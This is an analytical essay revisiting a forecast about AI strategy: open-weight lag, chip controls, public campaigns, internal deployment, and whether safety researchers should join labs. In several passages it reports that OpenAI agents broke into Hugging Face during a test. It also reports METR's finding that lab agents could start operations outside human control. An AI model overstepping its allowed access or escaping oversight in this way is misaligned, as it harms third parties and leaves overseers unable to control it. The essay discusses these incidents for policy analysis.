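Later evidence supports Lintz's estimate of the gap. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best released closed models in early December. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Both comparisons leave out the stronger models that American labs have not released, so China's true lag is probably longer.

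Lintz worried that export controls on chips "may not have enough time to bite", but they have proved more useful than he feared. Chinese labs could get around them by renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for much of this business, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

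To see how much this could matter, suppose each new Moonshot model is three months behind the best American one at release, and the next one comes six months later. Moonshot's lag grows from three months to nine between releases and averages six. With a year between releases, the lag grows to 15 months and averages nine. Adding three months to the average lag would not restore the two-year lead that older plans assumed, but it is worth doing. Lintz marked compute governance down only slightly, and he would have lost little by not marking it down at all.

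### Could Trump make a deal with Xi?

Lintz speculated that Trump might be better placed than a Democrat to negotiate a binding treaty with China. He compared this to the saying that "only Nixon could go to China." Richard Nixon was so well known as an anti-communist that few could accuse him of weakness for visiting Beijing in 1972.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no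 written statement from the talks mentions this agreement.

So far, this is weak support for the Nixon comparison. Joe Biden's officials held talks on AI with China in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers more military decisions, but Trump has not yet obtained any binding commitment that Biden could not have obtained.

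One of Lintz's readers on LessWrong proposed that the leading labs agree in advance to share the first AI capable of improving itself, then use it for alignment research for 12 months before letting it improve itself. Another objected that this relied on the companies that had done most to create the danger, and preferred to lobby the American and British governments to shut the labs down or nationalize them. This second commenter thought China and Russia might then stop racing as long as they had enough AI to watch their own populations. The commenter suggested that safety activists help the two countries get that surveillance AI, but saw only "a tiny shred of hope" in the plan. Giving this help would be repugnant, and it would also help governments use AI to entrench their power, which Lintz wanted to prevent.

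### Getting the public's attention

After ChatGPT came out, Lintz expected AI risk to stay in the news, helped by a 2023 statement on extinction risk that many prominent people signed. In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, he writes that it had faded from the news over the previous year, though this is his impression and not based on a count of articles. He also thought the AI safety community had lost the media battle when OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman in 2023. Of his proposed remedies, he wrote most about better stories, and he thought a good film could make a great difference. The last prominent books he could think of were *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0*, which he dates to 2013, though they came out in 2014 and 2017.

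The public needed less persuading than the press. Semafor reported that in polling for the public relations firm Edelman in November 2025, 32% of Americans were confident about AI and 17% wanted more of it in everyday life. Semafor found worries about AI in both parties. This supports Lintz's view that the public was concerned and that nobody was making use of that concern. However, many people who distrust AI care more about jobs or children than about extinction.

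Some of the communication Lintz wanted followed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, in September 2025. PBS's *Connections with Evan Dawson* interviewed Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, who wants a worldwide halt to AI development. By 2026, the Center for AI Safety was announcing in the headline of *AISN #73* that AI safety had entered the political mainstream.

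The sharpest change came from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* calls this the key incident that ended researchers' optimism, and its author came to think a pause or slowdown was "pretty likely". Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* includes proposals for labs to support a coordinated slowdown publicly, lobby for one and have staff work out the details. An open letter and resignations by lab employees added to the pressure. Lintz was right that the subject could return to the news, but no media campaign caused the break-in, and campaigners could only have proposals ready.

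Lintz recommended building a mass movement but listed "What are we pushing for?" among the unsolved problems. Several EA Forum commenters thought the answer was obvious. One accused him of ignoring "the elephant in the room", a pause in AI development. The commenter invited readers to a demonstration at the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, but admitted that only a handful of people were organizing it. Elmore asked anyone who agreed about mass movements to join PauseAI US or donate to it.

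A weaker form of the demand has since become respectable. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, but Amodei still opposes a general pause. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* was written by someone who began as an advocate of pausing and became more wary of it after talking to another researcher. Movements that ask for a halt and movements that ask for a wait of 60 to 90 days between models can protest together, but they would want different laws.

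## Unreleased models and working inside AI labs

Lintz wanted safety workers to warn the public about AI and to take jobs at the companies building it. He based his case for lab jobs on a forecast that labs would deploy more AI internally and release their best models later or never. Outsiders would then know little about the most dangerous systems and could do little to make them safer.

### Why a lab might keep its best model

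*The Game Board Has Been Flipped* gives three main reasons for this forecast. First, a lab might earn more by using a very capable model itself, for example to trade stocks, than by selling access to everyone. Second, it might prefer to use scarce chips to improve its other models, and investors were supplying so much money that it could afford to wait for revenue. Third, a lab whose AI had begun to speed up AI research would not want rivals to find out, and a public release makes a model's methods easier to copy.

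The argument about money has held up least well. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year because customers paid to use its models, and a lab that stopped selling its best model would lose many customers to a competitor. Lintz had noted that fierce competition could keep models available. The argument about research looks stronger now that Anthropic's staff estimate that AI speeds up their work about fourfold. But a lab can use a model internally for a few months and then sell it, so this is a reason to expect delayed releases more than permanent secrecy.

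One LessWrong commenter asked whether there was any trend toward longer delays before release and thought that labs were, if anything, releasing models sooner. The commenter estimated that OpenAI finished GPT-4's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, seven months before releasing the model. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was two to nine months, because Dario Amodei had given only a rough date for the training and Anthropic had released two versions. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but Lintz gave no figures.

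The same commenter pointed out that outsiders could fall further behind even if the delay stayed the same. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a seven-month delay leaves outsiders about 8 points behind. If AI doubled the speed of research, the same delay would leave them about 16 points behind. Lintz's conclusion about outsiders would therefore follow from faster progress alone, even if labs didn't change how they release models.

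Labs did have stronger models in late 2026 than the ones they sold. An internal Claude model produced the results on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it did badly in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Lintz had not listed this reason for holding back a model. A lab that decides not to sell a model may still let its staff use it, and Lintz worried that regulators would overlook this.

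### OpenAI's expected lead

Lintz also thought Stargate might give OpenAI a decisive advantage, if computing power is most of what AGI requires. He became "a little" less inclined to see labs like Anthropic as true competitors. This matters to safety researchers choosing an employer, because they will have little influence over the first AGI if their lab cannot keep up.

No such lead had appeared by November 2026. Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index. OpenAI's model scored 17 points lower than Anthropic's on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work and graded by hand by its staff. The comparison covers only released models, so either company could still have a much better one in private.

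Computing power may matter as much as Lintz supposed, since Anthropic bought a lot of it too. In October 2025, for example, it announced plans to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. Lintz's post noted that other companies seemed just as eager to spend on data centers, which was a reason to doubt that OpenAI's advantage would last.

### Who can do the better research?

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety group Redwood Research, replied to Lintz on the EA Forum that the previous year had been evidence against many of these claims. He said open-weight models seemed closer to the best closed ones than one or two years earlier. He also thought researchers at labs were mostly in a worse position to do research than those outside.

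Lintz replied that he meant the period around the arrival of AGI, when he expected labs to be "very locked down" and outsiders to have trouble even talking to people inside. He accepted that open models helped outside researchers, and offered to add some caveats. Both could be right, since Shlegeris was describing January 2025 and Lintz was predicting a later time. Shlegeris's description of open models still fits at the end of 2026, when the best open models are about three months behind the best released closed ones.

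Lintz also drew on Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside*, published the same day as his own post. Shlegeris considered a careless company in a hurry, where about ten employees seriously worry that its AI might act against human intentions. He thought these ten could substantially reduce the danger if they chose measures that needed few resources and that their colleagues would tolerate, with researchers elsewhere doing some of the work. Lintz argued that 11 people would surely be better than ten, and 30 far better.

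Some readers doubted that even the ten would achieve much. One, citing experience at Google, thought almost every useful safety measure makes somebody's job harder. This reader expected the group to get about 0.3% of the company's computing power, rather than the 3% Shlegeris had suggested, but agreed that 0.3% was enough for useful work.

The argument is also weaker for a lab that already employs many such people. One commenter on Shlegeris's post exempts Anthropic for this reason, but adds that it may still be a good place for research that other labs can use. Safety staff remain scarce across the industry. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that all of them might fit on one transatlantic flight. An extra researcher would probably add most at labs with few safety staff, which are the ones safety-minded people least want to join.

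Some work, however, can only be done inside a lab. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move from a large funder of AI safety research to a job helping design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. Outsiders can use open-weight models to study how such principles affect behavior, but they cannot decide which ones Anthropic uses.

### A warning shot from inside a lab

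Lintz reasoned that warning shots would become somewhat less likely if the most advanced models never left the labs. A warning shot is a visible incident, short of catastrophe, that alerts the public or governments. The biggest one so far came from a test inside a lab. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which lasted several days.

OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret, because the victim was another company. A lab could much more easily hide damage confined to its own computers. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warned that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Lintz's reasoning therefore still applies to failures that stay inside a lab.

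Three outsiders from METR and Redwood Research then helped to explain what had happened. They worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One was Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast Lintz had cited. According to The Decoder's summary, METR later said that a proper investigation would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior.

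METR had already examined unreleased models that spring. According to a summary of its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal model. METR concluded that the labs' agents could plausibly start a small operation outside human control, but could not protect it well against a determined effort to shut it down.

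Lintz divided researchers into insiders with access to unreleased models and outsiders without it. METR's staff got access without joining a lab, but only because the companies agreed. If labs become as locked down as Lintz expects, they could withdraw that access when it matters most.

### Will the lab change the researcher?

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US objected most strongly to the advice to work at a lab. She saw "no meaningful path to impact on safety" for a researcher there, and thought the job would do harm. A person who joined a lab to change it might gradually adopt its values instead, which she called capture. A non-disclosure agreement would stop them from telling others what they had learned. She also believed the effective altruism movement shielded Anthropic from scrutiny because so many effective altruists worked there.

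Elmore had considered a similar plan when she worked on wild animal welfare. It involved getting sympathetic people into American agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency, where they could nudge a decision when the time came. She decided against it after doing some interviews and looking at historical cases. She concluded that employees were likely to change before they had a chance to help, and that even fairly senior ones often had almost no say in what happened. For AI labs, she predicted that one in ten researchers would succeed, and called that estimate generous.

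One commenter agreed with Elmore that people somewhat overrate lab jobs, but said that much of the best safety research happens inside the companies. Another thought Anthropic's recent papers had helped make the case that AI is dangerous. Elmore asked what the papers had achieved, since they had evidently not persuaded Anthropic to stop developing powerful AI.

The most relevant reply to Elmore's prediction concerned effective altruists who take well-paid jobs, often in finance, to give money away. The commenter guessed that far more than a tenth of them had kept their values, but admitted having no data. The comparison also favors the labs, because a bank's aims have little to do with altruism, while an AI lab's plans may conflict with what the new employee came to do. Another commenter thought that labs and the people joining them would influence each other, and suggested that those people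 ask their friends to watch them for signs of capture. Elmore considered this naive about a contest between a few nonprofits and the most valuable companies in the world.

Nobody in the exchange had figures for safety researchers at AI labs. Elmore had studied government agencies, and her critics relied on impressions of people in other industries.

Lab jobs could be worthwhile even if she was right about one in ten. Suppose ten people join, nine of them are captured, and each of the nine does one unit of harm. The plan still does more good than harm if the tenth does more than nine units of good. With a success rate of one in two, each success would only have to outweigh one failure. The argument therefore depends as much on how much good or harm each person does as on the success rate.

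One commenter thought one success could easily be worth more than nine failures, if the success was a well-placed whistleblower who could alert the public to an obvious and immediate threat, such as a model that could help someone make biological or nuclear weapons. Elmore agreed that such a whistleblower would be "super useful", but thought the labs' values would spread back into the safety movement through the people working inside them. The commenter doubted that one more researcher at Anthropic would help.

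The harm from a failure is harder to judge. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that labs have plenty of talented applicants, so turning down an alignment job only leaves it to someone who doesn't care about existential risk. If so, a captured researcher hardly speeds the lab up, because the lab would have filled the post anyway. But the replacement could also do much of the ordinary safety work. The replacement probably would not press for an unpopular precaution, blow the whistle or resign in public, and the case for taking the job depends heavily on being willing to do these things. Halberstadt sensibly recommends stating one's red lines in public before starting.

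### Organizing, resigning or staying

Lintz suggested that employees organize inside labs for better safety measures, but he wasn't sure this was worthwhile if it drove the most conscientious people out of influential positions. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

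The letter avoided some of the difficulty Lintz foresaw. A lab can push out ten critics more easily than hundreds, and the signers asked for something that would also restrain their employers' competitors. The letter may have made it easier for Amodei to call for a slowdown in September, but the break-in at Hugging Face and a resignation at his own company may also have done so.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he also urged other staff to rethink their work. Lintz had urged his readers to do the same, but reached the opposite conclusion about lab jobs. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. This makes it hard to accuse him of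 promoting Anthropic, although he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared that competition would force it to cut corners later, so he was not the kind of whistleblower Elmore's critics had in mind. His warning carried weight because he had worked inside two leading labs. This counts in favor of lab jobs, at least for someone prepared to leave.

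Coxon's case also suggests that capture can happen while employees keep their fears about AI, because they can still do what the company wants. This is close to the outcome Elmore predicted. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Benton, who had worked under Hubinger, described many former colleagues as terrified of the systems they were building. But Coxon told Time that his colleagues felt something close to resignation about the race, and thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible.

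In October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped found modern deep learning, addressed these employees directly in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He wrote that motivated reasoning had long kept him from facing the technology's dangers. He acknowledged that employees had a real reason to stay because they could access far more information and resources than the public. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

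Bengio also invited readers to join groups like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and said that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His recruiting gave him an interest in the answer, but the new funding weakens one of Lintz's reasons for choosing a lab. Benton had already chosen METR, and others leaving a lab in 2026 could find well-funded safety work elsewhere, though not necessarily with the most advanced models.

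In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues against the view that AI companies and their employees should "Stop Unilaterally" and "Raise Awareness" whatever their competitors do. He would prefer a global pause, but wants a plan in case there isn't one. In his plan, the safety-conscious companies in the lead would stop together, use their lead to do alignment research, and release their AI just before a careless rival caught up. This requires good alignment teams inside those companies, and a researcher who quits weakens the team.

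Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agreed that preparing a fallback makes sense. But he thought that resigning while raising the alarm obviously works, and that reasonable forms of this campaign probably also help the fallback. Coxon's publicity supports the first claim. The second is harder to test because nobody can observe the alignment research a departing employee would have done in the last weeks before superintelligence.

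In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, rejected the fallback itself. He judged it by a rule he learned from Alexander's own essays, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. The fallback fails this test because every company that trusts itself would race ahead. His objection applies most strongly to staying to make models more capable, which the fallback also requires because the careful companies need a lead they can use. It applies less to someone who works only on alignment, unless that work mainly helps the company ship its next model, as Bengio fears.

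### Rules for models that stay in the lab

Lintz wanted regulators to stop relying on a model's release to trigger rules, because the most dangerous models might run inside a lab long before then. He also thought governments would need reporting requirements and whistleblowers to find out about these models. Shlegeris agreed that rules should cover internal deployment and had been discussing its risks for years. Bengio (2025) announced a Time op-ed, written with Charlotte Stix, that called for transparency and effective public oversight of internal deployment.

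California now has such a law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

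The law partly addresses Elmore's worry about non-disclosure agreements. It bars contracts that would stop employees who work on such risks from reporting a serious danger to the authorities. It does not give the same protection to someone who goes to the press or posts on the EA Forum. The companies also write the assessments themselves, and the highest fine is $1 million per violation, which is little to a company that raises billions. Congress has passed nothing comparable, though Amodei's plan would put independent evaluators inside the labs.

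California has also gone to court, suing OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, which it called a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Such a suit can punish a lab for harm that occurs during its own tests, but only after someone has discovered it.

European law is less clear. The EU's AI Act imposes its duties on companies that place a general-purpose model on the market. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, exempts some models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but under the same recital, models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves create duties, so a lab could still dispute whether the Act covers a powerful model that it never sells.
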